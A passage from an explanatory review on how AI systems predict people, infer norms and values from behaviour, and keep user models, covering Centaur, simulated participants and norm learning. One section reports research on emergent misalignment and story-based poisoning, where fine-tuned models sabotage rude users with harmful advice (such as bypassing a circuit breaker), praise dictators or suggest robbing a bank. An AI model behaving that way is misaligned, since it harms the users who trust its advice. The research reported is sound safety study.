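| GPT-4o | 0.61 | 0.94 |
| People | – | 0.48 |

GPT-4o's predictions departed from the expected-value rule in only about 3% of the problems. Reasoning had raised their correlation with the rule from 0.28 to 0.94, but their correlation with people's choices only from 0.48 to 0.61. Without reasoning, the models' answers matched neither people's choices nor the rule very well, and an analysis of GPT-4-Turbo's answers suggests that it sometimes ignored the probabilities. The results were similar when the researchers asked the models what share of participants would pick each gamble, or told them to make the choice themselves. When asked to predict the choices of monkeys instead, GPT-4o gave predictions that were less rational and closer to what people had done.

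In the second task, the language models had to infer people's preferences from their choices, rather than predict choices from preferences. In an earlier experiment by Jern and colleagues, participants saw 47 decisions in which someone chose one group of sweets over others. They ranked the decisions by how strongly each suggested that the person liked a particular sweet, X. Choosing X alone over a bag of two other sweets is stronger evidence than choosing it over one. The participants' rankings correlated at 0.98 with models that apply Bayes' rule to the noisy-choice formula, as in the garden example. Liu and colleagues had the language models compare the decisions in pairs, because GPT-4-Turbo could not rank all 47 at once. GPT-4o's ranking correlated at 0.97 with the participants'. In a harder version with electric shocks instead of sweets, the correlation was 0.87.

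People therefore overestimate one another's rationality much as the models do. This helps explain why a model's reading of someone can seem perceptive even when its predictions are poor. If an assistant wrongly concludes that the walker likes the garden, her colleagues may agree with it. Their agreement shows that the inference is natural, but it is little evidence that it is true.

Liu and colleagues ran the second task in April and May 2024, and developers have since replaced all five models, so the exact figures may not hold for assistants in 2026. Greater capability alone may not solve the problem, because the stronger models generally followed expected value more closely in the gambling task. A more serious limitation is that the gambles were abstract and the models knew nothing about the person choosing. An assistant that has seen a colleague's last fifty decisions is in a better position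 to predict the next one.

### Training on choices

One remedy is to train a model on what people chose instead of on what they wrote. Binz, Akata and colleagues did this in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (*Nature*, 2025). They trained their model, Centaur, on Psych-101, a dataset of 10,681,650 choices by 60,092 participants in 160 psychological experiments. Some participants picked repeatedly between two slot machines, while others memorised letters, learned to sort objects into categories or chose between lotteries.

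The researchers rewrote each session as plain text, with the instructions first and then everything the participant saw, chose and received as feedback. According to *Centaur* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the paper, they used experiments that had publicly available data and could be put into words without losing much information. This excludes a good deal of human behaviour, including most of what depends on sight, movement or timing.

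The researchers started from Llama 3.1 70B, an openly available language model from Meta with 70 billion parameters. They left those parameters unchanged and added low-rank adapters, small trainable components that amount to 0.15% of the model's size. During fine-tuning, only errors in predicting the participants' responses counted, so the model was not trained to predict the instructions. The training took about five days on a single graphics processor.

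For the main test, Binz and colleagues held out 10% of the participants in each experiment. Centaur was given a held-out participant's session up to a given point and predicted the next choice. The researchers compared it with Llama before fine-tuning and with cognitive models that psychologists had designed by hand for particular tasks. They also tested experiments that were not in the training data. The table shows the error scores converted into the typical (geometric mean) probability that each model gave to the participant's actual choice.

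| Test | Centaur | Llama before fine-tuning | Cognitive model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants in familiar experiments | 64% | 56% | 57% |
| Familiar task with a new story | 60% | 53% | 54% |
| Familiar task with a third option added | 66% | 54% | 38% |
| Logical reasoning, absent from the training data | 19% | 15% | – |

Centaur did better than the cognitive models in all but one of the experiments where the researchers had one to compare. In the test with a new story, participants looked for treasure by magic carpet, whereas the training data contained the same task with spaceships. The researchers also tested Centaur on six more kinds of experiment, including moral decisions and economic games, and report that it predicted people well in all of them. Its uncertainty about a choice was also a good guide to how long participants took to make it.

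The comparison with cognitive models is less decisive than it looks in the table. Binz and colleagues gave each cognitive model one set of parameters for all participants. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) point out in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* that psychologists usually fit such models to each individual, so this procedure puts the models at a disadvantage. In the third row, the cognitive model's parameters came from a similar task with two options. It scored 38%, while random guessing among three options would score 33%, so it was a weak baseline.

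In *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, Oh and Gobet (2026) trained fourteen models smaller than Centaur on the same data. With large enough adapters, a model of 0.6 billion parameters matched their reproduction of Centaur on new participants, although it was more than a hundred times smaller. Across the eight models they could compare most fairly, fine-tuning reduced the error by 0.188 on average, while going from the smallest to the largest model in a family reduced it by only about 0.02.

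In eighteen experiments from outside the training data, however, larger models were clearly better, and only three of the fourteen fine-tuned models beat the best model without fine-tuning. A small model can therefore learn most of what the data contain about familiar experiments, but in a new situation, the broad knowledge that a large model already has from text seems to matter more than millions of recorded choices in other situations. This is encouraging for ordinary assistants, because they mostly deal with situations that psychologists have not studied in experiments.

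### Does the model use the task or only the pattern of choices?

A person's earlier choices often predict the next one. Someone who has pressed the same key five times will probably press it again, and an observer can predict this without knowing what the key does. If Centaur succeeded mainly by using such patterns, it would have learned little about how people respond to rewards, risks or instructions.

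Several groups have tested this by removing or replacing parts of the transcript. *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks* (Xie and Zhu, 2025) found that Centaur kept much of its accuracy when it saw little more than the sequence of past choices. *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?* (Liu and Ding, 2025) tested three changes to the text of the four tasks on which Centaur does best: deleting the instructions, deleting everything except the choices, and replacing the instructions with an order to always output the letter J.

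Centaur still did better than the cognitive models on two of the four tasks when only the choices were left, and on all four when the instructions were missing or replaced. Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur does not really understand instructions and depends on superficial statistical cues. But they also found that it predicted significantly better with the original text than in any of the altered conditions, so it was making some use of the information they removed.

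The instruction to output J is also weaker evidence than it appears. Centaur was trained to predict participants' choices, and the transcript after this false instruction still showed participants choosing between keys according to the task. Anyone trying to predict their next choice should have ignored the instruction too. Deleting the instructions has a similar weakness, because the rest of the transcript reveals much of the task. In a gardening task, for example, the feedback shows how many points participants would have earned by planting a tree they rejected.

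Oh and Gobet tested whether the models were only continuing a pattern of key presses. They kept the layout of the transcript but replaced the details of what participants saw, and the results of their choices, with generic placeholders. A model that only continued the pattern would predict almost as well without those details. Across about thirty experiments, the masking removed 75.7% of the information the models had learned, and their predictions became worse than random guessing. Oh and Gobet also shuffled the order of trials in two experiments. This made no difference where the trials were independent, but it did where each trial depended on earlier responses.

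These results are evidence against the strongest version of the objection, that only past choices matter. They are not conclusive, because some of the loss may come from the placeholder-filled transcripts being unlike anything in the training data. Oh and Gobet also tested their own smaller models, so the evidence about Centaur is indirect. Models of this kind probably use both the content of the task and the pattern of earlier choices, in proportions that vary from task to task.

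### Prediction and explanation

Many cognitive scientists object to Centaur on other grounds. They argue that a model could use all the right information and predict every choice without helping psychologists understand how people think. Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, call Centaur a model of behaviour without cognition. A theory of memory proposes a mechanism, such as traces that fade, and that mechanism rules out some patterns of behaviour. For example, no serious theory allows memories to become easier to recall the longer they are left alone. Orr and colleagues argue that Centaur's method would fit data showing this pattern as readily as it fits real data.

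Orr and colleagues also question whether Centaur is given the same experiments as people. In a "go/no-go" task, participants have to react to some signals and hold back for others. Centaur reads a description of the task, and nobody has tested whether people given the written version behave in the same way.

Bowers and colleagues (2025), in *Centaur: A model without a theory*, add that Centaur lacks the most basic limits of the human mind, and behaves in wildly implausible ways when researchers change a task slightly or give it absurd instructions. They value the dataset but argue that predicting behaviour successfully does not explain it. Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, tried to show this by reproducing Centaur's results without its training. They gave other language models a description of the treasure-hunting task, retrieved from documents,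 and these models fit human choices nearly as well as Centaur did, in some cases with no statistically significant difference. If models with no special training on human choices can do this, a good fit is poor evidence that Centaur works as a mind does.

Binz and colleagues had already argued in the original paper that Centaur's predictions can help find where existing theories fail, though they do not present it as a finished theory. In their example, participants chose between two products after seeing ratings from four experts of differing reliability. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, generated the hypothesis that people pick the product with more positive ratings and use the most reliable expert to break a tie. The researchers turned this into a formula, which fitted the choices better than the three explanations in the original product-choice study but much worse than Centaur.

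The researchers then looked at the choices that Centaur had predicted well and the formula had not. In all of them, people had preferred the product with fewer positive ratings because a more reliable expert recommended it. So they replaced the strict two-step rule with a weighted average of the two considerations. On a standard measure of fit, where lower is better, the score fell from 181.7 to 71.7, about the same as Centaur's 72.5. The new formula is also short enough for a person to read.

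This is a good answer to the claim that prediction cannot contribute to explanation, although it is one example and people supplied the explanation. It doesn't answer the criticism that Centaur itself explains nothing, and Oh and Gobet accept the same criticism of their own models. They recommend using such models to estimate how much of people's behaviour in an experiment can be predicted at all, so that psychologists can see how much a theory could improve.

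An assistant's inability to explain people's behaviour matters mainly when their circumstances change. A model that has learned only which events usually follow others may have no basis for predicting what a colleague will do once their contract or childcare changes.

### Simulated people

Researchers increasingly use language models to stand in for people, as mock participants in experiments, respondents in opinion surveys or residents of simulated communities. Simulating a person is harder than predicting their next choice, because the model has to produce the whole sequence of choices itself.

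Namazova and colleagues illustrate the difference with a task in which one of two options pays off more often, until the two swap without warning. Suppose a participant picks the first option 55 times and then the second for the remaining 45 trials. A rule that repeats the participant's last choice predicts 98 of the 99 later choices correctly. But when the rule repeats its own last choice instead, it picks the first option 100 times and never makes the switch that the task was designed to study.

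Centaur has a milder form of this problem. On simulated data from this task, it predicted choices better than Llama, but when it made the choices itself, it adapted less well after the switch. In some runs it kept choosing the option that was no longer rewarded. Llama's behaviour looked more natural. The comparison data came from a standard learning model rather than from people, but Namazova and colleagues found similar failures with human data. In a card-sorting test new to Centaur, it made many more errors than people do, both by sticking to an old rule and by losing track of the right one.

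A third task shows that a simulation can match people's total score but reach it in a different way, so how closely it seems to resemble people depends on the measure. Participants choose between two slot machines and have either one free choice or six. With six choices, people explore more at first, because what they learn will be useful later. Binz and colleagues report that Centaur, running on its own, earned about as many points as people did (54.1 against 52.8) and explored to a similar degree. Namazova and colleagues looked at how often Centaur picked the better machine at each step, and found neither the effect of having more choices ahead nor the human pattern of improvement.

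In a simulated community, such errors can spread, because each resident's output becomes part of what the others respond to. Models used as assistants may be particularly unsuitable for simulating communities. Developers train them to be helpful after the initial training on text, and Oh and Gobet cite a 2026 study by Binz and colleagues which found that this further training makes models behave less like people. If it makes every simulated resident accommodating, the community will be more agreeable than any real one, and adding residents won't correct that. A planner who tested a controversial parking scheme on such a community might see far too little opposition.

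Whether a simulation is good enough also depends on what it has to predict. Suppose half the employees in an office want to work from home four days a week and the other half never want to. If every simulated employee answers "two days", the simulation matches the average exactly, but no real employee wants two days, and a policy based on that answer might please no one.

Predicting the average is the easiest of these tasks, but the gambling study shows that models can fail even at that. Liu and colleagues asked models directly for the share of participants who would choose each gamble, and the answers again leaned towards the gambles with higher expected value. They warn that policies or experiments designed around simulated choices could repeat economists' old mistake of modelling people as perfectly rational.

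Models more easily miss the spread of people's responses. When the models in that study reasoned step by step, repeated runs on a random set of 1,000 problems gave the same answer to each problem every time, even with a setting that normally makes answers vary. Real participants often disagreed, so fifteen identical simulated participants made the group look more uniform than it was. Giving the simulated person a demographic profile did not change the overall result.

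Training on individual sessions seems to help a model reproduce the differences between people. In the treasure-hunting task, some people repeat whatever choice last led to a reward, some plan ahead using what they know about the routes, and others mix the two. When Binz and colleagues ran Centaur repeatedly on this task, its runs showed the same range of strategies and, like the human data, clustered at both ends.

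Centaur predicts an individual's choices using the transcript, which contains everything the participant has done so far in the session. This is probably the main reason it can do better than an average. Its training data include almost nothing else about individuals. Binz and colleagues say that they would like to add age, personality and social background, and that most of the participants come from Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies. For a participant from elsewhere, the model's first predictions are based on other people's choices, and only her own choices during the session can correct them.

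## Can an agent learn how to behave by watching people?

An agent that can predict what people will do still has to decide how to act among them. A delivery robot in a park may correctly predict that most visitors will walk round the lawn, but not know whether it is allowed to drive across it. People rarely write such rules down, so an agent has to learn many of them by watching.

### What people do and what they approve of

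A descriptive norm is a regularity in what people commonly do, while an injunctive norm is a rule about what they should do. An agent can establish a descriptive norm by counting how often people do something, but the count does not show whether they approve of it. For example, office workers might all leave at five only because they have a train to catch.

People also break rules they endorse. Suppose 70 of the 100 employees in an office leave dirty mugs in the sink, and 90 say that everyone should wash their own. At least 60 employees must be doing something they disapprove of. A kitchen robot that copied the majority would leave dirty dishes in the sink too, and most of the staff would object.

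### Three detours round a lawn

As with wants, an agent can infer a norm from behaviour only if it makes an assumption about how the norm affects what people do. Suppose the delivery robot assumes that a visitor walks round the lawn with probability 0.95 if a norm forbids crossing it. Without a norm the probability is 0.2, since some people prefer the path anyway. Each detour multiplies the odds of the norm by 0.95/0.2, or 4.75. If the prior probability of the norm is 0.1, the odds start at 1 to 9. One detour raises them to 4.75 to 9, a probability of about 0.35.

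Crossing the lawn has a probability of 0.05 if the norm exists and 0.8 if it does not, so seeing one person cross divides the odds that the norm exists by 16. Suppose also that the probability of a bystander telling off someone who crosses is 0.3 if the norm exists and 0.02 if it does not. Seeing this happen then multiplies the odds by 15.

| What the robot has seen so far | Probability of the norm |
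|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.10 |
| One person walks round | 0.35 |
| A second person walks round | 0.71 |
| A third person walks round | 0.92 |
| A fourth person crosses | 0.43 |
| A bystander tells the fourth person off | 0.92 |

The calculation treats the detours as independent. This is reasonable for three strangers, but one person's reasons usually persist from day to day. If she is among the 20% who would walk round anyway, she will probably do so every time. If each person always took the same route, her second and third detours would add no evidence and the probability would stay at 0.35. Without a norm, three strangers would each need their own reason for the detour, and the chance of that is 0.2³, or 0.008. But strangers can also share a reason, such as wet grass, and then three detours give little more evidence of a norm than one.

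The figure of 0.95 depends on people mostly obeying the norm. If half the visitors would cross despite it, three detours raise the norm's probability only to 0.63. A rule that people often break is therefore hard to learn from compliance, so the robot has to rely more on their reactions.

Tan and Ong (2019), in *Bayesian Inference of Social Norms as Shared Constraints on Behavior*, proposed that people reason in a similar way. In their model, each person has their own desires but everyone in a setting shares the same norms, so an observer can pool evidence about a norm from many people. The model includes an actor, who may break a norm, and a judge, who may object, and the norm can influence both.

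They tested the model on 200 participants in the United States with two stories, one about returning a tray in a restaurant and one about littering. For each story, some participants estimated how likely each action was given particular norms and desires. The researchers put those estimates into Bayes' rule and compared the results with the conclusions other participants drew. The best version of the model, in which the norm affects both what people want and what they do, had an average correlation of 0.94 with participants' judgements. Participants thought a norm less likely after the actor broke it and more likely again after the judge objected, as in the lawn table.

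The littering story gave clearer support than the tray story, where a version of the model with desires but no norms did as well as the best version. Many participants were also sure of both norms before anyone acted, so the experiment is a weak test of how people learn unfamiliar norms.

### Learning rules in a simulated orchard

Oldenburg and Tan (2024), in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, built artificial agents that learn norms in this way. Their agents live in a small simulated world and gain reward by eating apples, which grow back more slowly as a nearby river gets dirtier. The learner considers 68 possible norms. Some are prohibitions, such as a ban on taking apples from someone else's territory. Others are obligations, which have a trigger, a goal and a deadline. For example, if more than 30% of the river is dirty, a cleaner must clean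 it within 20 steps.

The learner assumes that all other agents know the norms and try to gain as much reward as the norms allow. For each possible norm, it uses the noisy-choice formula to calculate how likely each action would be if the agent obeyed that norm. If an agent walks past ripe apples in a neighbour's territory without picking them, this is evidence for the ban on picking apples there, because an agent with no such norm would probably have picked them.

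With 68 possible norms there are about 3 × 10²⁰ possible sets of norms, far too many to check. The learner therefore updates the probability of each norm separately, as if it were the only one in force. As a result, the same behaviour can count as full evidence for several norms. Suppose the park lawn has a flower bed in the middle, and the robot considers two norms, "keep off the grass" and "keep away from the flowers", each with a prior of 0.1. Both predict the detours equally well. After three people, separate updates raise each probability to 0.92. A joint calculation raises each to only 0.51, because either norm is enough to explain what people did, and the probability that both are in force is 0.05.

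In the main test, the learner watched three experienced agents that followed five norms. It accepted a norm once its probability reached 0.95. After 300 steps it had found 83% of the active norms on average, whereas methods that learn habits from reward and punishment can need millions of steps. But only 32% of the norms it accepted were active, so it accepted roughly four real norms and nine spurious ones. Some of the spurious norms overlapped with real ones, as in the flower-bed example. Others came from situations that never arose. The agents cleaned the river so regularly that it never became very dirty, so learners concluded that moving about was forbidden when the river was more than 55% dirty.

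The learner also missed a real obligation. Farmers had to pay their cleaners in apples, but they had to chase the cleaners to do so and often failed. The learner treated these failures as evidence that the obligation did not exist, so its confidence in the norm averaged only 0.4 at the end.

Practising all five norms helped the group collect more apples and leave fewer fields barren. When new agents replaced those that died, a ban on eating too many apples survived even when each agent lived for only 50 steps. The obligations died out even with lifespans of 600 steps, partly because each newcomer had only one or two agents in the same role to watch.

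When three learners started without any established norms, they converged on a shared set, many of which served no purpose. Nothing in the simulation could have corrected this, since no agent ever approved or objected. Formally, a norm in the simulation is just a rule that all agents follow at least a certain share of the time, and the designers built the agents to comply with whatever norms they inferred. The experiment therefore shows that an agent can quickly learn the rules people keep, but not that it can find out which rules people endorse. Oldenburg and Tan suggest adding sanctions, which would give agents both evidence of a norm and a reason to follow it.

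### Learning generosity from a cooking game

In *Culturally-attuned AI*, Oliveira, Li and colleagues (2025) at the University of Washington asked whether an agent could learn how generous to be from human players. They recruited adults living in the United States, 190 who identified as white and 110 who identified as Latino. Participants played a version of the video game *Overcooked*, in which they had 60 seconds to cook and deliver as many onion soups as they could. A second cook, which participants did not know was a computer program, had to walk further for onions and kept asking for help. Participants could leave an onion on a shared counter, but this left them less time for their own soups.

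In the first round, Latino participants shared 0.24 onions per soup they delivered and white participants shared 0.14. The difference was statistically significant, but the published figures imply that group membership accounts for only about 4% of the variation between players. Gender also seemed to influence sharing, and the white group was 78% women while the Latino group was 52%, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of culture.

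The researchers then used inverse reinforcement learning to infer a reward function for each group from 2,958 short sequences, each starting when a player picked up an onion and ending when they put it down. Both reward functions assigned a value of 1 to having onions in one's own pot. The value of the other cook having an onion was 0.08 for the white group and 0.27 for the Latino group. The agent that learned from Latino players favoured sharing more than the other agent did, including in six kitchens with different layouts.

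In a further test, the agents could keep their money or give some to a poorer agent, and the agent that had learned from Latino players again gave more. The researchers had to tell the agents that an onion in the game corresponded to money in this task, so the agents did not discover the similarity themselves. The researchers also did not have people do this task, so nobody knows whether the two groups of players would differ as the agents did.

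The study measured how much people shared, but not how much they thought people should share. Even the amount was easy to change, because participants who received help in the second round shared significantly more in the third. Generosity is also hard to tell from other motives in a single setting, where a player might simply enjoy using the counter. *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) argues that an observer has to watch people in several different groups to separate altruism from their own rewards. The cooking game shows that an agent can learn a group's average behaviour, but calling that behaviour the group's values requires more evidence.

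### How examples change a language model's conduct

The agents in the orchard and the kitchen had explicit rules or reward values that a researcher could read. A language model can learn how to behave from examples without having explicit rules or values of this kind. Fine-tuning, the further training that turned Llama into Centaur, makes the model more likely to produce a chosen set of texts. If a general tendency, such as helpfulness or spite, makes many of those texts more likely, training can strengthen that tendency, which may then appear in situations that none of the examples covered.

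*Story Imprinting* (2026) demonstrates this with short stories about people. The researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 6,000 stories in which one character asks another for advice. In 100 of them, the person seeking advice turns rude and the helper starts giving subtly harmful advice in a friendly tone. Another model then played the user in conversations about new situations. The fine-tuned model gave harmful advice in 16% of conversations in which the user became rude, and in none where the user stayed polite. A model trained only on the harmless stories gave harmful advice in 0.9% of the rude conversations. In one conversation, the model trained on all 6,000 stories gave careful advice about a kitchen circuit breaker that kept tripping, then recommended bypassing the breaker after the user insulted it.

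In a second experiment, the helpers gave good advice about spreadsheets. No character said the helpers disliked the work, but the narrator described body language that suggested they did. A model fine-tuned on these stories became less likely to choose a spreadsheet task. It could not have copied that decision from the stories, because no character made it.

### Narrow training with broad effects

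In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, praising dictators or recommending crimes. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, reports that such answers made up 20% of responses to eight selected questions and 6% of responses to a broader set of 48. Researchers call the effect emergent misalignment. It largely disappeared when Betley and colleagues presented the same code as material for a security course.

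*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) found the same effect in models trained on bad advice in eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. Good advice on the same subjects did not cause it. When asked for quick ways to make money, one model trained on incorrect car advice suggested robbing a bank. The effect also appeared when the researchers gave a model no examples of bad answers and only rewarded it for producing them.

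Fine-tuning on text written by people instead of by a model caused broad misalignment only if the fine-tuned model had become slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned. After training on insecure code, further training on about 200 harmless examples was enough to remove the misalignment completely.

### Does the model infer an author?

One explanation is that language models learn to infer what kind of person wrote a text. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) defines a persona as the traits, values and style that persist across everything one speaker writes. A model that can infer the persona from the first paragraph will predict the second one better, so training on text should favour this ability. Fine-tuning on thousands of harmful answers would then give the model evidence about their author, because a reckless or malicious person is much more likely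 to write them than a careful, well-meaning expert. If the model starts to write like such a person, its answers on every subject change. The security course fits this explanation, because a good teacher has an honest reason to write insecure code.

Wang and colleagues looked for such a persona inside GPT-4o using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into separate features. They found one feature they called a "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the original model give malicious answers, and weakening it suppressed such answers in the misaligned models. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found comparable features in four openly available models. When they searched a million web documents for text related to these features, they repeatedly found stories about villains and domination.

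Nadaf found that spreading a fixed amount of bad advice across four subjects did more harm than the effects of each subject and of variety itself would add up to. Bad advice in four subjects is better evidence of a bad adviser than bad advice in one, because ignorance of a single subject can't explain it. Similarly, in the lawn example, three strangers are better evidence of a norm than one because their private reasons differ.

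*Story Imprinting* adds that a model picks up more habits from characters who resemble it. In one set of stories, helpful characters talked about bees when someone told them not to do something, and dismissive characters talked about crows. A model fine-tuned on these stories mostly picked up the habit of talking about bees. When the researchers instructed a model to play a dismissive character, it picked up more from the dismissive characters. This suggests that the model uses the examples to learn about a type of character and matches its own role to that type.

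### Rival explanations

The main alternative explanation is that broad misalignment is a by-product of training. The changes that make a model better at giving bad car advice may also affect unrelated behaviour, without the model inferring anything about an author. Both explanations are compatible with a toxic-persona feature, because training could strengthen that feature just for helping to produce wrong answers. Finding the feature therefore does not show how the model came to rely on it.

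Nadaf tried to separate the two accounts in a model with 14 billion parameters. Before any harmful fine-tuning, he identified a pattern of activity that distinguished reckless speakers from cautious ones. When he removed this pattern throughout fine-tuning, the share of misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero. Removing a random pattern of the same size made no difference. This is good evidence that the persona exists before fine-tuning and contributes to the misalignment. But the removal also stopped the model from learning the narrow task, so it may have prevented misalignment by blocking the training as a whole.

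The security-course comparison also gave a different result in his model. At the first step of training, insecure code pushed the model towards misaligned answers slightly more than the same code in an educational setting. By the end of training, however, the models trained on the educational version gave more misaligned answers (4.5% to 8.0%) than those trained on the plain insecure code (1.8% to 5.2%). If the model were mainly inferring the author's intentions, the educational setting should have led to fewer misaligned answers.

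The way a model is trained also affects how widely it generalises. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) shows that an unsafe persona spreads further beyond its training subject when researchers adjust only the earlier layers of a model than when they adjust only the later ones. The text implies the same author in both cases, so the implied author cannot explain the difference. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) reports that new behaviour spreads more widely when the model learns it in a context close to its default persona. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026), however, reports that none of the changes tested in the learning schedule clearly avoided the broad effect without making the model worse at the narrow task.

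In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) say the question remains open because each explanation has been tested on different models and data. They fine-tuned eight models on thirteen datasets using the same procedure. On a scale from 0 (no change) to 1 (the worst possible conduct), the models' averages ranged from 0.001 to 0.565, with no clear relation to model size. The highest average may partly reflect lost ability. The fine-tuning method reached only part of the lowest-scoring model, which may explain its score.

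They also found that the usual test questions can miss changes. Models trained on insecure code gave no misaligned answers to the eight standard questions, but they became more discriminatory. So a theory that explains only how often a model gives malicious answers leaves out much of what fine-tuning changes. For now, there is fairly strong evidence that narrow training can strengthen an existing persona, while the claim that models do this by inferring an author is plausible but much less well supported.

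### Watching people or reading their rules

A developer can also give a model written principles. In Constitutional AI, for example, a language model judges behaviour against principles written in ordinary language. People can use a written rule to state directly what they approve of. If half the visitors to the park cross the grass despite a "keep off the grass" sign, the robot can conclude that people often break the rule. Without the sign, it would probably conclude that there was no rule.

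People can also read a written principle, argue about it and correct it, while training examples are harder to check. Only 1.7% of the stories that taught GPT-4.1 to sabotage rude users contained any sabotage, so a reviewer who read 50 at random would have had a 43% chance of seeing no sabotage.

But a sign doesn't list its exceptions. The robot can't learn from it whether a paramedic may cross, though it might learn this by watching one cross without anyone objecting. Principles broad enough to cover these cases, such as "be considerate", need interpretation, and a language model interprets them using what it has already learned from human text. Oldenburg and Tan add that some norms are closer to skills than to rules. Recognising a polite greeting is easier than producing one, which an agent may learn mostly through practice.

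Cultural differences are another argument for observation. Rajesh Rao, the cooking-game study's senior author, says that developers should not build one universal set of values into AI systems, because cultures have their own (University of Washington, 2025). An earlier version of the study, *Culturally-Attuned Moral Machines* (2023), argues that an agent should acquire the moral codes of the community it operates in. Oliveira and colleagues accept that an agent could also learn a community's prejudices this way, and they propose filters to block discriminatory or illegal behaviour. Somebody has to decide what the filters block, so this form of learning by observation still depends on principles that people have chosen in advance.

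The two methods can correct each other. Oldenburg and Tan suggest that a language model could read a community's written rules and use them to set the prior for each norm, which the agent would then revise by watching people. A robot that has read the sign should start confident that the lawn is off limits. If it then sees families picnicking there every day, and the park wardens see them and don't object, it should conclude that the rule has lapsed.

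## How does an agent record and revise what it concludes about a person?

An agent that deals with the same person for months needs a record of what it has concluded about them. Computer scientists call a system's representation of a particular person a user model. Many agents keep theirs in a knowledge base, a store of explicit statements that the agent can search and revise. For the colleague who declined seven of eight Friday meetings, the agent must decide what to record, how confident to be in it and what would justify changing it.

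### From stereotypes to observed habits

*User Modeling via Stereotypes* (Rich, 1979) describes Grundy, an early program that suggested novels as a librarian might. New users entered a few words about themselves, which Grundy used to activate stereotypes, clusters of traits that Rich expected to occur together. Rich did not want to rely on long questionnaires, partly because psychologists had found that people often describe themselves inaccurately.

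A stereotype gave values for some traits, usually between −5 and 5, and each value had a confidence rating from 0 to 1000. For example, the "sports person" stereotype set the taste for thrills at 5 with a rating of 700. Every user also started with an "any person" stereotype, whose middling values had such low ratings that almost any other information would override them. When stereotypes gave different values for a trait, Grundy averaged them, giving more weight to those with higher ratings, and lowered the confidence rating of the result. When one woman said that she was a feminist and an intellectual, Grundy combined those two stereotypes with a third, "woman", and put her piety at −3 with a rating of only 423.

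Grundy also stored a justification for each entry, which let it trace a mistake to its source. A user named John Greene included "Jewish" among the words he chose to describe himself. Grundy inferred from this that he was politically liberal and interested in religious questions, and it suggested a novel about a young woman who nearly becomes a nun. When he said the novel did not appeal to him, Grundy asked about its reasons for the suggestion, starting with the least certain, until he confirmed that he had no interest in the relationship between man and God. It corrected that entry and left the others unchanged.

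Grundy could also revise the stereotypes themselves. If a prediction failed, the stereotype might be wrong, or Grundy might have applied it to the wrong person. It could not tell which, so it lowered the ratings of both the prediction and the cue that had activated the stereotype. Rich saw that a new case should count for less when many earlier cases support the old value. But storing the number of cases behind every prediction would have burdened the system heavily, so Grundy always gave the old value the same weight. Like a scheduler that stores 0.8 without the count of Fridays, it had no record of how much evidence supported each value.

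Rich tested Grundy with 23 people. They liked the sound of 102 of the 141 books it suggested using their user models (72%), compared with 54 of 114 books chosen at random (47%). Some of the difference may come from better descriptions rather than better choices, because Grundy described the random books with random facts and the others with facts chosen to appeal to the user.

In the 1990s, according to the review *Interface agents*, researchers moved from hand-written user models to models based on behaviour. *Learning Interface Agents* (1993), by Pattie Maes of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), describes a program that learned to help someone use a particular application. It watched and imitated the user, took corrections when it acted wrongly, and learned from hypothetical examples the user gave it. Such an agent could learn, for example, to move messages from the accounts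 department into a folder if its user always did so. MIT News reported in 1995 that agents of this kind could also query one another about what they would do in a given situation, which would help an agent whose user had done little so far.

An agent that learns from repeated actions avoids its designer's prejudices about groups, but it learns only habits within one application. A program that files messages cannot record that its user is worried about money or preparing for a wedding. Language models removed this restriction because they can turn almost any observation into a sentence about a person.

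### One observation in the General User Model

*Creating General User Models from Computer Use* (Shaikh, Sapkota and colleagues, 2025) presents the General User Model, a system that records and revises conclusions about a person. It observes everything the person does on a computer and builds a knowledge base of statements about them, each with a confidence score. The paper's running example is its first author, who likes to put off writing by looking at ice-cream recipes.

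When he types or clicks, the system takes a screenshot. A model that can read images turns the screenshots into text and describes what he did across up to ten of them. In this example, they show him switching between YouTube and Overleaf, an online editor for scientific papers. The system stores this observation, with its time and source, separately from any inferences it draws.

Before it draws any conclusion, the system runs a privacy audit based on the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, which holds that sharing information is acceptable if it fits the norms of the setting. A language model looks up what the system has already recorded about the user's attitude to privacy. It then answers five questions: whether the user is disclosing anything new, what kind of data it is, whom it concerns, who would receive it and whether the system should pass it on. In the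 paper's example, the audit blocks a professor's banking password because he has never shared such details with colleagues.

Next, a language model writes that the user seems distracted because he keeps switching between a recipe video and his paper. From this reasoning it produces the statement "User periodically views ice cream recipes while writing." It then rates its support for the statement as 6 on a scale of 1 to 10. Its instructions call for caution in this rating, since a person may only have glanced at something that appeared on the screen.

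This score is the model's overall impression of how strong the evidence is. The model doesn't apply Bayes' rule, which would mean calculating how probable the screenshots would be under rival explanations, such as that he is planning a dinner party. Only a comparison with the facts can show whether such impressions are reliable.

The model also estimates how long the statement will stay true, which might be a few minutes for "he is eating ice cream" and years for "he is a PhD student". Older statements rank lower in later searches, and short-lived ones are meant to drop faster. This doesn't require evidence that anything has changed, so the system can stop relying on a statement about today's deadline without seeing him submit the paper. But the estimate is a guess based on how long such facts usually last, so it may be wrong for a particular person, such as a student who leaves the university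 after a month.

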